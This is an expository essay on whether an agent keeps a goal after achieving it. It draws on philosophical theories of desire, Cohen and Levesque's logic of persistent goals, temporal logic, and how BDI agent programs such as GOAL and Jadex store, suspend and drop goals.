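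This objection is right about Sam, but it doesn't refute the idea that contents include times. Sam presumably wanted from the start to spend a while looking at the falls, so when he first sees them he has only begun to get what he wanted. Similarly, a guard who arrives in the evening wanting the door shut until dawn doesn't acquire a new goal when he shuts it. Lauria describes a case in which a new desire does seem to appear. Sally wants to go for an hour's walk and denies that she wants to walk for longer, but after an hour she still wants to walk. Lauria says she discovers that she wanted to walk all day, but it seems at least as natural to say that she has formed a second desire.

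This answer could make the death of desire principle impossible to refute. Whenever a desire appears to outlast success, we can insist that the person wanted something longer-lasting or more specific than she said. We need an independent way to find out what would satisfy her.

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue in *Getting what you want* that someone can want something even if getting it wouldn't be enough to satisfy any desire they have. Suppose Millie is eating a biscuit and wants to drink milk, but she believes the only milk she can get is spoiled, and she isn't disposed to drink it. Grant and Phillips-Brown assume that if drinking any milk at all would satisfy a person's desire, that person is disposed to do whatever they believe will result in their drinking milk. Millie isn't, so her desire must be one that fresh milk would satisfy and spoiled milk wouldn't. Even so, she wants to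 drink milk.

Millie is speaking literally when she says she wants milk, even though she also wants fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If someone presses her, Brigitte has to take it back. But Millie doesn't have to take back her claim when someone points out that she wants fresh milk, because she wants both.

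Grant and Phillips-Brown use another example to avoid the possible objection that Millie *is* disposed to drink the spoiled milk and that some other desire, such as not wanting to be sick, is stopping her. Trina wants a tree in her garden to block her view of a neighbour's hideous plastic statue. She believes that the only trees she can get today are bonsais, which are too small to hide it. If somebody offered to plant one for her, she wouldn't mind either way. No competing desire is holding her back. Although a bonsai is a tree, it wouldn't give her what she wants.

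We can use the same test on the guard. Suppose someone offers to push his door shut for a second and then let it swing open again. The offer doesn't interest him, which is evidence that he doesn't just want the door shut for a second. The messenger may be satisfied as soon as the latch catches. This is evidence that their goals differ in content, and it doesn't assume that the principle is true.

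Grant and Phillips-Brown's argument also shows that the principle needs rewording. Suppose Millie takes a gulp from the carton without noticing the smell. She now believes she has drunk milk, but she may still want to drink milk. *The Logic of the Liver* treats believing that *p* as equivalent to believing that one's desire for *p* is satisfied, but Millie believes only the first. The principle is more plausible if a desire ends only with the belief that it is satisfied. Likewise, a goal's content may be more specific than the words we use to report it, so an agent can make those words true without achieving the goal.

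Some goals also have conditions. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) discusses Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley's view that some desires are conditional and are cancelled if their condition fails. Someone may want an ice cream later if she still feels like one. If she doesn't, and has no ice cream, her desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. The guard may want his door shut *if he is on duty*. When a colleague takes over at three in the morning, the goal no longer applies to the rest of the night, so the guard hasn't failed if the door then blows open.

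But a goal's times and conditions only determine when an agent has achieved it, not whether the agent still has it afterwards. So at dawn we can still ask whether the guard has the goal.

### Goals that nobody has any more

We can also keep (c) by taking "goal" to mean the content of a goal attitude. An archer who has hit a target can still call it her target because she aimed at it, even though she is no longer aiming at it. Similarly, "the messenger's achieved goal" can refer to the door's being shut, which she aimed at and brought about, even if her goal attitude ended when she saw that she had succeeded. Claims (a) and (b) are about the attitude, so they don't conflict with (c) on this reading.

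This view also makes sense of what people say about once-only goals. The climber can describe reaching the summit of Etna as the one goal she has achieved in her life, although she stopped pursuing it decades ago. The view also allows for a goal whose content comes true and later stops being true. If the wind later opens the messenger's door, she has still achieved her goal, because the door was shut when she needed it to be. If the messenger is wrong about the latch, the view gives the same result as treating achieved goals as former goals. She has lost the attitude, and the content she aimed at has not come true.

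On this reading, though, (c) does not describe an agent's present state. The guard and the messenger both aimed at a shut door and got one, so each can call it an achieved goal. But only the guard still has a goal attitude, and to explain that we need either a goal that lasts until dawn or a dormant disposition. These explanations give the same result for the guard until dawn, but different results for the messenger who is wrong about the latch. A disposition explains why she goes back without having to decide again, but adding a time to the content of her goal does not.

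The definitions of a goal differ most about agents who believe they have finished. The table shows whether the agent still has the goal under each definition, including one based on Lauria's view of desire.

| A goal is what the agent… | Guard on a calm night | Messenger who has shut her door | Climber back from Etna | Messenger who is wrong about the latch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finds good | Yes, if a shut door still seems good | Yes, if a shut door still seems good | Yes, if having climbed it still seems good | Yes, if a shut door still seems good |
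| represents as what ought to be | Yes, if it is that the door stay shut until dawn | No | No | No |
| intends | Yes, because he intends to shut the door again if it opens | No | No | No, although she hasn't achieved it |
| is disposed to form intentions about | Yes | Not that the door be shut, but she may keep the goal of having shut it once | Yes, while she would go back if she learnt that she had missed the summit | Yes, the goal of having shut it once |

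## The logic of persistent goals

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque published a logic in which an agent's goal ends as soon as the agent believes it has achieved the goal. James Creel's master's thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005), describes the logic as a specification for designers of artificial agents. We use it here to give exact forms to claim (a), that to have a goal is to be set on bringing something about, and claim (b), that no one is set on bringing about what they believe already holds. We can then work out what follows from them.

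### Worlds, beliefs and choices

The logic describes an agent's state of mind in terms of possible worlds. A world is a complete linear sequence of past and future events. At any moment, some worlds fit what the agent believes, and she believes *p* if *p* is true in all of them. If Nora doesn't know whether the tea has run out, it has run out in some of the worlds she thinks possible and not in others.

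The agent implicitly chooses some of the worlds she thinks possible, and she has *p* as a goal if *p* is true in all the worlds she has chosen. I will write BEL(p) for believing *p* and GOAL(p) for having *p* as a goal. The logic requires at least one chosen world, so an agent can't have both *p* and its opposite as goals. It also requires that she think every chosen world possible. Cohen and Levesque call this second constraint realism, and it separates goals from idle wishes. Someone who is sure she was born can't have the goal of never having been born, because she thinks no world in which she wasn't born is possible.

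Realism has an odd consequence. If an agent believes *p*, then *p* is true in all the worlds she thinks possible. The chosen worlds are among these, so *p* is true in all of them too, and *p* is one of her goals:

BEL(p) → GOAL(p)

Anyone who believes that Paris is in France therefore has Paris being in France as a goal. Side effects also become goals. Bratman's marathon runner has wearing down his sneakers as a goal, because they wear down in every world he has chosen.

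Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, defend realism against this objection. They suggest thinking of such goals as things that hold in the worlds the agent intends to bring about, rather than as things she is pursuing. This is a reasonable defence of the logic, but it implies that GOAL doesn't mean what "goal" ordinarily means. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, revise the logic and replace GOAL with CHOOSE, which is less misleading.

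### Achievement goals

To get closer to the ordinary notion, Cohen and Levesque require that the agent believe *p* is not yet so. They first define LATER(p), which means that *p* is false now but will be true at some later time. An achievement goal is then

A-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(¬p)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Paris's being in France is no longer a goal of this kind for anyone who knows some geography.

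The second half of the definition requires *p* to be false in every world the agent thinks possible. This is stronger than the first half, where LATER(p) implies only that *p* is false now in the worlds she has chosen. So a messenger who isn't sure whether her latch caught can't have an achievement goal that the door be shut. Because the logic assumes that agents are aware of what they don't believe, she can still have the achievement goal of *believing* that it is shut, which is a fair description of someone who goes back to check.

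The definition still admits some trivial goals. Requiring *p* to be false now excludes what is already true, but not what the agent expects to happen anyway. Suppose that at midnight Nora believes the sun isn't up but will be later. LATER(the sun is up) is then true in every world she thinks possible, and so in every world she has chosen. She therefore has an achievement goal that the sun be up.

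### Two exits, and a third

An agent could have an achievement goal for a second and then lose it. To describe commitment, Cohen and Levesque add a condition about when she may stop:

P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER(p)))

Here ∨ means "or", and □ means "now and always from now on". BEFORE(r, s) means that if *s* ever comes true, *r* comes true first or at the same moment. So an agent with a persistent goal keeps choosing worlds in which *p* comes true later, at least until she believes that *p* is already true or that it never will be.

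Cohen and Levesque describe an agent with only these two exits as fanatical. If the messenger learnt that her employer had changed his mind and wanted the door open, she would have to go on trying to shut it. They therefore also define a persistent goal relative to a further condition *q*:

P-R-GOAL(p, q) = GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q), ¬GOAL(LATER(p)))

If *q* is that her employer wants the door shut, she may give up her goal once she believes he doesn't.

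Unlike the other two exits, the third is optional. When the messenger believes her employer has changed his mind, the logic allows her either to stop choosing worlds in which the door is shut later or to continue. She can't continue once she believes the door is already shut or never will be, as a small example shows.

### The door in four worlds

Suppose that at eight o'clock the guard and the messenger each see that their door is open. For simplicity, suppose also that each thinks only four courses of events are possible, and that the door never moves after ten.

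| World | At eight | At nine | From ten on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | shut | shut |
| B | open | shut | open |
| C | open | open | shut |
| D | open | open | open |

The messenger needs her door shut by nine and doesn't care what happens to it afterwards, so she chooses A and B. The guard wants his door to stay shut, so he chooses only A.

At eight the door is open in all four worlds, so its being open is trivially a "goal" of both agents, although both are on their way to shut it. But in A and B the door is open now and shut later, so LATER(shut) is true in every world that either agent has chosen. Both also believe that the door is open. Each therefore has an achievement goal that the door be shut, and the goal is persistent if they keep it until they see that they have succeeded.

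By nine each has shut the door and can see that it is shut. This rules out C and D, so they think only A and B are possible. The messenger's chosen worlds are still A and B, and the guard's is still A. The door is now shut in all of these worlds, so neither agent believes that it is open. LATER(shut) is false in all of them, since it requires the door to be open now. Both parts of the definition of an achievement goal have failed, so neither agent has the persistent goal any more.

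Neither of them decided to give it up. To keep her goal, the messenger would have to choose a world in which the door is still open at nine, and realism rules this out because she thinks no such world is possible. Believing that the door will never be shut would end her goal in the same way. Realism and the meaning of LATER make her stop, while the BEFORE condition only prevents her from stopping too early.

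The logic therefore gives two different answers about achieved goals. Claim (c), that an achieved goal is still the agent's goal, is false of persistent goals, because a persistent goal can't outlast the agent's belief that it is achieved. The claim is true if a goal is anything GOAL applies to, but GOAL(shut) is true of both the guard and the messenger at nine, and also of anyone who walks past and notices the door. The guard and the messenger have the same relation to the shut door on both readings.

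The logic can still distinguish the guard from the messenger on a calm night by the futures they have chosen. The guard has chosen only one world, and the door stays shut in it, so GOAL(□shut) is true of him. This goal isn't trivial, because he thinks B is possible and so doesn't believe that the door will stay shut. GOAL(□shut) is false of the messenger, because he has also chosen B.

Suppose the messenger's latch never caught, so the door is open at nine. She still believes it is shut, and her persistent goal lapses as before. If she discovers her mistake at ten, the logic allows her to choose worlds in which the door is shut later, but it doesn't imply that she will, because her original commitment lasted only until she first believed the door was shut. This account doesn't fit well with the way she turns round at once without reconsidering.

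Another odd feature is that the BEFORE condition concerns what will actually happen. Suppose two messengers are crossing the room at eight in the same state of mind, but one will lose interest at half past eight. Only the other has a persistent goal at eight. Creel points out that an agent need not be aware of this condition and so may be mistaken about her own commitments. The condition also differs from a disposition, which depends on what the agent *would* do.

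### Intending to have acted

Cohen and Levesque define an intention as a special kind of persistent goal. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. If the messenger shuts the door by stumbling against it, she hasn't done what she intended.

Someone can also intend a result without having settled on an action. To intend that the door be shut, the messenger must have the persistent goal of having done something that led to its being shut. Just before acting, she must have believed that she was about to do something with that result, and must not have chosen for her particular action not to have that result. If the wind slams the door before she gets there, her persistent goal that the door be shut is over, but she hasn't carried out her intention.

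Because an intention is a persistent goal, the agent must also believe that its content is false. Munindar Singh showed in 1992 that this requirement causes a problem when an agent needs to repeat an action. In one of Creel's examples, a climber has to jump and then grab a ledge. She jumps, misses and lands back on the ground, so she should now intend to jump again. But the content of that intention is that she has *just* jumped, having believed she was about to, and she believes this is already true. She therefore can't intend to jump, although she can still intend the whole sequence of jumping and grabbing.

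Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions as ways of producing results, and that the results differ each time. A lumberjack intends each stroke of the axe to make a deeper cut than the last. Someone who rings an alarm twice intends the second ring to warn whoever is within earshot then. They conclude that nobody should intend an action for its own sake. This explains the climber, who wants her second jump to take her to the ledge that the first didn't reach. It is less convincing for a child bouncing on a bed, who seems to intend each bounce for its own sake. She probably isn't counting her bounces, so it is hard to claim that she intends each one as a way to have bounced once more than before.

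Singh also objected that the theory doesn't let an agent have two intentions at once unless she knows in advance how she will combine their steps. If Alice has to post a letter and buy bread, she may not know which she will do first. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to personally bring something about, from a strong one, which also requires a plan that the agent believes she is now carrying out. Alice can have two weak intentions and work out the order as she goes.

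### What the exits leave out

Singh's most striking objection concerns a theorem that Cohen and Levesque proved about persistent goals. They assumed that nobody persists with a goal for ever, so every agent eventually stops choosing worlds in which *p* comes true later. Suppose that Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. He must eventually give it up, and he can do so only if he comes to believe either that Kohl is there or that this is impossible. If he never comes to believe that it is impossible, he must come to believe that Kohl is there. If he is also never wrong when he believes that, Kohl really will be on top of Everest. The theorem guarantees this even if neither of them does anything to bring it about.

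Creel and colleagues respond by assuming that agents don't procrastinate for ever. Unless an agent comes to believe that her goal is impossible, she will at some point form a strong intention to achieve it. This assumption makes the agent act before the world has to change. But I think the example also points to a simpler mistake, since the two exits leave out most of the reasons people give up goals. Singh would presumably get bored with Kohl's mountaineering, or find something better to do. If he could give up the goal out of boredom, it would no longer follow that Kohl reaches the summit.

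The relative version doesn't completely solve this problem, because *q* can be any condition at all. If *q* is that the employer wants the door shut, the agent has a recognisable commitment. If *q* is that nothing more amusing has come up, the agent is hardly committed but fits the definition equally well. A full account of commitment would have to specify which conditions are good enough.

The definition also doesn't specify when an agent should act. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot called Bobby that leaves every task until the last possible moment. When its owner asks for dinner at seven, Bobby leaves for the shop just before it closes, is delayed by an open bridge and comes home with nothing. Bobby may have had a persistent goal of cooking dinner the whole time, since "later" sets no deadline. In the paper's logic,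 an intention pairs an action with a time, such as buying food at two o'clock. Bobby's intentions, taken together, must also be coherent with its beliefs. If it intends to cook because it assumes some friends are coming, it should drop the intention when it learns that they aren't, even though cooking is still possible and dinner isn't made.

Other logics treat intention as a basic notion instead of defining it in terms of goals. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) give intention equal status with belief and desire and hold that it can't be reduced to them. They describe different kinds of agents by imposing different conditions on how long beliefs, goals and intentions last. This is more flexible, but one attraction of Cohen and Levesque's approach is that their definitions imply that a persistent goal ends when the agent believes it has succeeded.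 If intention is basic, a designer has to add a rule to that effect, and could add a different one instead.

### Eventually and always

Persistent goals don't describe the guard very well, because he doesn't believe that what he wants is false. At nine his door is shut, and for all he knows it will stay shut. Temporal logic, which adds expressions for time to ordinary logic, can describe his goal more directly. Besides □, it uses ◇, which means "now or at some later time", and U, which means "until". With these symbols we can write down several goals that all sound like "the door is shut":

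| Goal | In temporal logic | If the wind opens the door at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| The door is shut at some time | ◇shut | The agent has already achieved it |
| The door is shut from now on | □shut | It has failed for good |
| The door is shut until dawn | shut U dawn | It has failed for good |
| Whenever the door is open, it is shut again later | □(¬shut → ◇shut) | The agent needs to shut the door again |

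The first is the messenger's achievement goal. The others are maintenance goals, and only the last describes a guard who would shut the door again after a gust. This last formula is equivalent to □◇shut, which means that at every moment, the door is shut then or at some later moment. No finite period is long enough to achieve it. It also allows the guard to leave the door open for a year each time, so a practical version would add a time limit.

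Some goals fit neither description. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) discusses a rescue drone whose goals are to reach its destination eventually and to visit another location before it gets there. The second goal concerns the order of events, so the drone could visit both places and still fail to achieve it.

### Goals that become inactive

Khan and Lespérance's logic allows an agent to have goals of any of these forms. It also separates the goals an agent has from the ones she is pursuing. Her prioritized goals are ranked by importance and can conflict with each other or even be impossible. The logic derives her chosen goals, which correspond to intentions, by taking all the futures that fit what she knows and going through her prioritized goals, starting with the most important. If some of the remaining futures achieve a goal, the procedure keeps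 only those futures, and the goal is active. Otherwise, the goal is inactive and the procedure moves on to the next one.

In their example, an agent has three goals, in order of priority: always to be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and always to be happy. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, but that she can be both rich and happy. At first she pursues wealth and happiness, and the PhD goal is inactive. When she goes bankrupt, always being rich becomes impossible, so the PhD goal becomes active. Happiness then becomes inactive, because it is incompatible with the PhD and ranks below it.

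The PhD was on her list all along, so she doesn't have to adopt it again when it becomes active. An inactive goal leaves the list only if she separately drops it. Her pursuit of happiness ends although she hasn't achieved happiness, found it to be impossible or decided to drop it. Neither of Cohen and Levesque's conditions for giving up a goal covers this case. Khan and Lespérance accept that their chosen goals are less persistent than Bratman's intentions, because their agent reconsiders everything after each event to pursue the best combination of goals.

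An achieved goal doesn't become inactive in this way. After each event, the logic replaces a goal with whatever remains to be done. For example, if the goal is to do one thing next and then another, it becomes the goal of doing the other next once the first is done. Once the messenger has shut her door, nothing remains to be done for the goal ◇shut. It is still on her list, but every future achieves it, so it no longer affects what she does, even if the wind then opens the door. The guard's goal □◇shut is different because all of it remains however often he shuts the door. After each gust, it still requires the door to be shut at some later time.

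This is a better account of the two agents than Cohen and Levesque's, and it doesn't need dispositions. But it can't describe the messenger who is wrong about the latch, because Khan and Lespérance use knowledge instead of belief, and nobody can *know* that an open door is shut. They leave the extension to belief for future work.

### Goals that stay achieved

Oetsch and Nieves (2018), in *A Knowledge Representation Perspective on Activity Theory*, treat achieved goals the opposite way from Cohen and Levesque. Activity theory, which began in Soviet psychology, explains what people do in terms of a motive and a hierarchy of goals that serve it. Oetsch and Nieves want a logic that could help a smart assistant work out what someone is doing and what they still have to do. Their example is *fika*, a Swedish coffee break with a cinnamon bun or a sandwich. Before someone can eat the sandwich, they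 have to open the fridge and get a plate.

In the logic of persistent goals, each basic goal is a statement that is true if somebody has achieved the goal and false if not. Once the statement becomes true, it stays true. Suppose someone's goal is to have an empty glass on the table, and she puts one there. If she later fills the glass or puts it away, it is still true that she has achieved her goal. The logic can also express the order in which goals were achieved, such as that she got a plate before she ate a sandwich.

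Nobody can therefore achieve the same goal twice. Oetsch and Nieves name this rule after Heraclitus, who is supposed to have said that no man steps in the same river twice. If someone decides to have another coffee, she has a new goal, and Oetsch and Nieves would write the two goals as *coffee1* and *coffee2*. This resembles Creel and colleagues' solution for the person who rings an alarm twice. Both logics rule out aiming at something one has already done, so the second attempt must have a different content.

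Claim (c) is true in this logic, but only because the logic's basic goals are achievements, not states of mind. The messenger's goal of having shut her door stays achieved even if she never thinks of the door again. The rule fits the guard less well. If he shuts his door after each of three gusts, he has achieved three goals, which nobody could have listed in advance without knowing how often the wind would blow. A single goal of having kept the door shut all night would fail at the first gust.

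## How agent programs store, pursue and drop goals

A logic of goals describes which goals an agent has at each moment, but a working program also needs a rule for removing a goal from its memory. Many such programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) approach, which builds on Bratman's theory of planning. A BDI program stores facts about its surroundings, a list of goals and a library of plans, and it uses the facts and goals to choose a plan. Programmers call the stored facts "beliefs", whether or not the program believes anything as people do.

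### A state to reach and a way to reach it

In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues distinguish two things a program can store about a goal. A declarative goal describes the state the program should bring about, such as the door being shut. A procedural goal is a set of plans for bringing about that state, such as walking to the door and pushing it. BDI platforms of the time typically stored only the plans, because a program in fast-changing surroundings has little time to work out what to do from a description of the goal.

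Suppose the messenger is a robot that stores only a plan for shutting the door. It has no description of a shut door to compare with what its sensors detect, so if a draught shuts the door while the robot is crossing the room, the robot will still walk up and push. If it pushes and the latch doesn't catch, it will stop because it has reached the end of its plan. It also can't detect that shutting the door has become impossible, or that another of its plans will open the door again.

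Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a hungry cat that plans to reach food on a table by jumping onto a chair and then onto the table. Once the cat is on the chair, someone moves the chair away from the table, so the cat plans a new route via a shelf. On the shelf it finds other food and eats that instead. If someone had moved the food rather than the chair, the cat could have carried out its original plan and still been hungry. So a plan can fail while its goal is still achievable, or succeed without achieving the goal.

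Their solution is to store a goal as Goal(s, P, f), where s is the state to achieve, P is a set of plans and f is a condition for giving up. If the program already believes s or f, it does nothing. Otherwise it picks a plan from P that suits the circumstances and starts it. It abandons the plan as soon as it believes s, which counts as success, or f, which counts as failure. If the plan ends and the program believes neither, it picks from P again. The messenger robot would now stop halfway across the room if the draught shut the door, and would push again if the latch didn't catch.

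A description without plans would not be enough either. Winikoff and colleagues point out that the program could then adopt goals it has no way of achieving, such as making the rain stop.

### One definition and one life cycle

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a goal by the outcomes that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. By an outcome they mean a whole progression of a system, which is a series of states together with the actions that lead from one to the next. The definition therefore covers goals about a single state, a stretch of time or actions.

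When a program adopts a goal, the goal starts out suspended, meaning that the program has stored it but isn't pursuing it. Once the program activates the goal, it makes a plan and starts carrying it out. It may suspend the goal again, for instance when a more important one comes up, and keep the half-finished plan for later. It may also drop the goal, which deletes the goal and whatever is left of the plan from memory.

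Each goal comes with rules for these changes. A rule pairs a condition on the program's beliefs with one of three actions: activate, suspend or drop. The program applies the rules before it does any planning or acting, and if a plan ends and no rule applies, it makes another plan. Four common types of goal differ only in their rules:

| Type of goal | Activate | Suspend | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
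| Perform (push the door) | At once | No rule | When a plan for it has run to the end |
| Achieve (get the door shut) | At once | No rule | On believing that the door is shut or can't be shut |
| Query (find out whether the door is shut) | At once | No rule | On believing that it is shut or that it isn't |
| Maintain (keep the door shut) | On believing that the door is open | On believing that it is shut, once the plan has ended | No rule |

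A program with the perform goal stops once it has pushed the door, even if the door is still open, in which case a program with the achieve goal would try again. Only the maintain goal has no rule for dropping it, so it stays in memory no matter how often the program succeeds.

### The two doors as programs

Suppose the messenger robot has an achieve goal and the guard robot has a maintain goal. Each robot's program repeats its instructions many times a second.

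```
achieve(door shut)
    if the goal is suspended: activate it
    if the goal is active:
        if "door shut" or "door can't be shut" is a belief:
            delete the goal and its plan
        else if there is no plan: make one
        else: take the next step of the plan

maintain(door shut)
    if the goal is suspended and "door open" is a belief:
        activate it
    if the goal is active:
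        if there is a plan: take its next step
        else if "door shut" is a belief: suspend the goal
        else: make a plan
```

On a night with one gust of wind, the programs go through these states:

| Time | What has happened | Messenger's goal | Guard's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Both doors are open | Active | Active |
| Nine | Each robot has shut its door | Deleted | Suspended |
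| Midnight | The wind has opened both doors | None | Active |
| Five past midnight | The guard has shut its door again | None | Suspended |

A designer can end the guard's shift by adding a rule that drops the goal at dawn. In this scheme a program can drop only active goals, so if the goal is inactive at dawn after a calm night, the program activates it just to delete it.

Between nine and midnight the guard robot puts no effort into its goal, which seems to conflict with the definition. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues reply that a program activates a suspended goal as soon as doing so is possible and useful, so in principle the program still puts effort into it. On this reading, claim (a), that to have a goal is to be set on bringing something about, is about what the program *would* do.

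In Jadex, a framework for building BDI programs, a maintain goal instead stays active but idle while its content holds (Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues, 2005, *Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems*). The robot would shut the door after a gust whether its goal was suspended or active but idle.

In the Jadex example, a team of robots cleans a museum by day and guards it at night, and each robot has to keep its battery charged. If a robot's goal were only to maintain a charge of at least 20 per cent, it would go to the charging station when the charge fell below 20 and leave as soon as it was back at 20. Jadex therefore allows a second condition, such as a charge of 100 per cent, that has to hold before the goal becomes idle. This complicates the dispositional definition, on which believing that G does not hold leads an agent to intend G. The robot's belief that its charge is below 20 per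 cent leads it to aim at 100 per cent, so the definition would need to include two contents instead of one.

### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose that at nine neither latch catches, but faulty sensors indicate that both doors are shut. The messenger robot deletes its goal and the guard robot suspends its own. At ten somebody repairs the sensors, and both programs register that their doors are open. The guard's goal becomes active again, so the guard shuts its door. The messenger has the same belief and the same plans for shutting doors, but it never shuts its door because it no longer has the goal.

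The human messenger turned round at once when she learnt about the latch. To reproduce her behaviour, a designer could give the robot the goal of keeping it true that the door *has been* shut at least once since the robot arrived. The program would then have to store the goal indefinitely, keep a record of when the door was shut and correct that record when it learns of the mistake.

Jadex also handles the case where the sensor gives no reading. If the program has carried out plans for an achieve goal but can't determine whether they worked, the goal enters a final state called Unknown, and the program removes it as it would a successful one. A maintain goal can also enter an Unknown state, but only until the program can tell whether the content holds. The goal then becomes idle or the program resumes work on it.

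A designer can also make the program replace a deleted goal. Goals in Jadex can have a creation condition, and whenever it comes true, the program creates and adopts a new goal of that type. A museum robot creates a cleanup goal when it knows of some waste and isn't already cleaning, and removes the goal when the waste is in a bin. If the messenger robot created an achieve goal whenever it believed its door was open, it would get a new one after the repair and after every gust. It would then behave like the guard, even though it deletes each goal on success.

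### The commitment rule in GOAL

Some languages don't leave deletion on success to the programmer. In GOAL, which de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, every program has a belief base and a goal base, and nothing that follows from the beliefs may be a goal. If B stands for believing something and G for having it as a goal, then

Bφ → ¬Gφ

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, by contrast, everything an agent believes is also one of its goals. Their achievement goals are closer to the goals of this language, but an agent can have an achievement goal only if it believes that the goal's content is false. In this language, the agent only has to lack the belief that the content is true, so a messenger who isn't sure whether the latch caught can still have the goal that the door be shut.

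The language's default rule is blind commitment, under which a program drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved that goal. This is stricter than the rule for persistent goals, which also lets an agent drop a goal it believes is impossible. A programmer can override the default with an instruction to drop a goal, but no instruction can add a goal that the program believes it has already achieved. GOAL's website also gives blind commitment as the default, and specifies that a program drops a goal when it has *completely* achieved it.

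In the shopping program that de Boer and colleagues use as an example, a goal is deleted only when the program believes it has been completely achieved. The user wants two books, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Bratman, and enters them as a single goal. Once the program believes it has bought the Dennett, buying the Dennett is no longer one of its goals, but buying both books still is. If the shop then cancels the order for the Dennett and the program removes its belief that it has bought the book, the axioms of the language imply that buying the Dennett is a goal again, because it follows from a goal that the program still has. If the user had entered the books as two separate goals, the program would have deleted the first one after the purchase, and the cancellation would not restore it.

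Later versions of the language also let a programmer test whether the program has achieved part of a goal. For example, a program stacking three blocks can check that the bottom two are in place while the whole tower is still a goal. So claim (c), that an achieved goal is still the agent's goal, is true of the parts of a goal until the program achieves the whole.

### Properties instead of a definition

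*A Property-based Approach for Characterizing Goals* (Braubach and Pokahr, 2009) lists nine properties that are useful in a goal, without trying to draw a strict line between goals and other things. Five come from earlier work by Rao and Georgeff: a program should keep its goals unless it has a good reason to give them up, and the goals should be consistent with each other, possible to achieve, known to the program and not yet achieved. Braubach and Pokahr add four more: a program should be able to create and end goals, it should be able to suspend them, goals may last for a long or short time, and a goal need not lead to any action.

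Winikoff and colleagues require the same first five properties but interpret "unachieved" more strictly. They say a program should *drop* a goal to achieve something once that thing is true. Braubach and Pokahr require only that a program not *pursue* a goal it assumes it has achieved, so the program can keep the goal in memory. This makes claim (b), that no one is set on bringing about what they believe already holds, compatible with claim (c).

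The last property on the list conflicts with van Riemsdijk and colleagues' definition. A program might have the goal that another program finish a job, but be unable to help. Their definition wouldn't count this as a goal, because the program puts no effort into it. Braubach and Pokahr would count it, since the program may later learn how to help and the other program may finish the job anyway. They add that in PRS, an early and influential BDI system, a goal lasts only as long as the program is carrying out plans for it, so a guard running on PRS would have no goal on a calm night.

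### Goals about a course of events

A temporally extended goal concerns a whole course of events, such as reaching a place without ever climbing a steep slope. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) gives the example of a personal assistant that has to book a meeting and then keep the participants available until it takes place. The paper's program first suspends this goal and adds an achieve goal, which it pursues until the meeting is booked and the participants are available. It then deletes the original goal and adds a maintain goal to keep them available.

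This resembles the dispute about whether Sam's desire to see Niagara Falls gives way to a new desire once he sees them. The user of the personal assistant has the same goal throughout, but the program stores three goals, and one of them replaces another on success. The number of goals depends on whether we count what the user wants or what the program stores.

The example also shows a limit of this method. One reason to keep the goal after booking the meeting was to find a new time if an important participant dropped out. But when Dastani and colleagues prove that their method works, they assume that a condition never fails once the program has started to maintain it, so the proof doesn't cover a participant dropping out.

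A program may also have to pursue several temporally extended goals at once. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan, 2024) tests a way of doing this on a simulated Mars rover. The rover moves around a 21-by-21 grid with holes in ten of its cells. It has to perform experiments at various places, return to base at some point after each one, recharge at some point, and never let its battery run out. If it can do all the experiments on one charge, a single return to base at the end is enough for all of them.

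The program represents each goal as a small state machine that tracks how much of the goal remains. For an experiment, the machine advances when the rover finishes the experiment and again when it returns to base. To decide what to do next, the program simulates many random ways of interleaving its plans and takes the first step of the most successful one. The rover completed every experiment when it had between 8 and 11 to do. With 15, it completed an average of 14.5 over 50 runs. Yao and colleagues note that a single recharge may not have been enough to complete all the experiments in some of the random layouts.

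These machines can also move backwards. The machine for recharging advances when the rover reaches the base, but if the rover leaves before it has recharged, the machine returns to its starting state and the rover has to go back. If the rover leaves after recharging, nothing happens, because the program has already dropped the whole goal. The rover also doesn't need to repeat an experiment once it has done it. The program restores an achieved subgoal only if the subgoal stops being true while the rest of the goal still depends on it.

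### Keeping a goal or deleting it

A program's designer chooses whether it keeps a goal after achieving it, and the best choice depends on what the program should do if the goal later turns out not to be met. A program that deletes the goal can move on to other tasks, but it can't recover if it was wrong about having succeeded. Keeping the goal makes recovery possible, but the program then has to keep checking, and it may interfere with changes that people want. For example, a guard robot that keeps the goal of having a door shut will close it even when a cleaner has propped it open to let the floor dry.

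The choice does not always show in behaviour, though. One museum robot might create a new cleanup goal for each piece of waste, while another permanently stores the goal of maintaining a clean floor. Both start cleaning when they find waste and stop once they have binned it. On the dispositional definition, both have the goal that the floor be clean. In the first robot, the condition for creating cleanup goals serves as this goal, and each cleanup goal serves as an intention. While the floor is clean, that robot's list of goals contains no cleanup goal, although the robot would start cleaning as soon as it noticed a sweet wrapper.

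## What the definitions mean for specifying an AI system's objective

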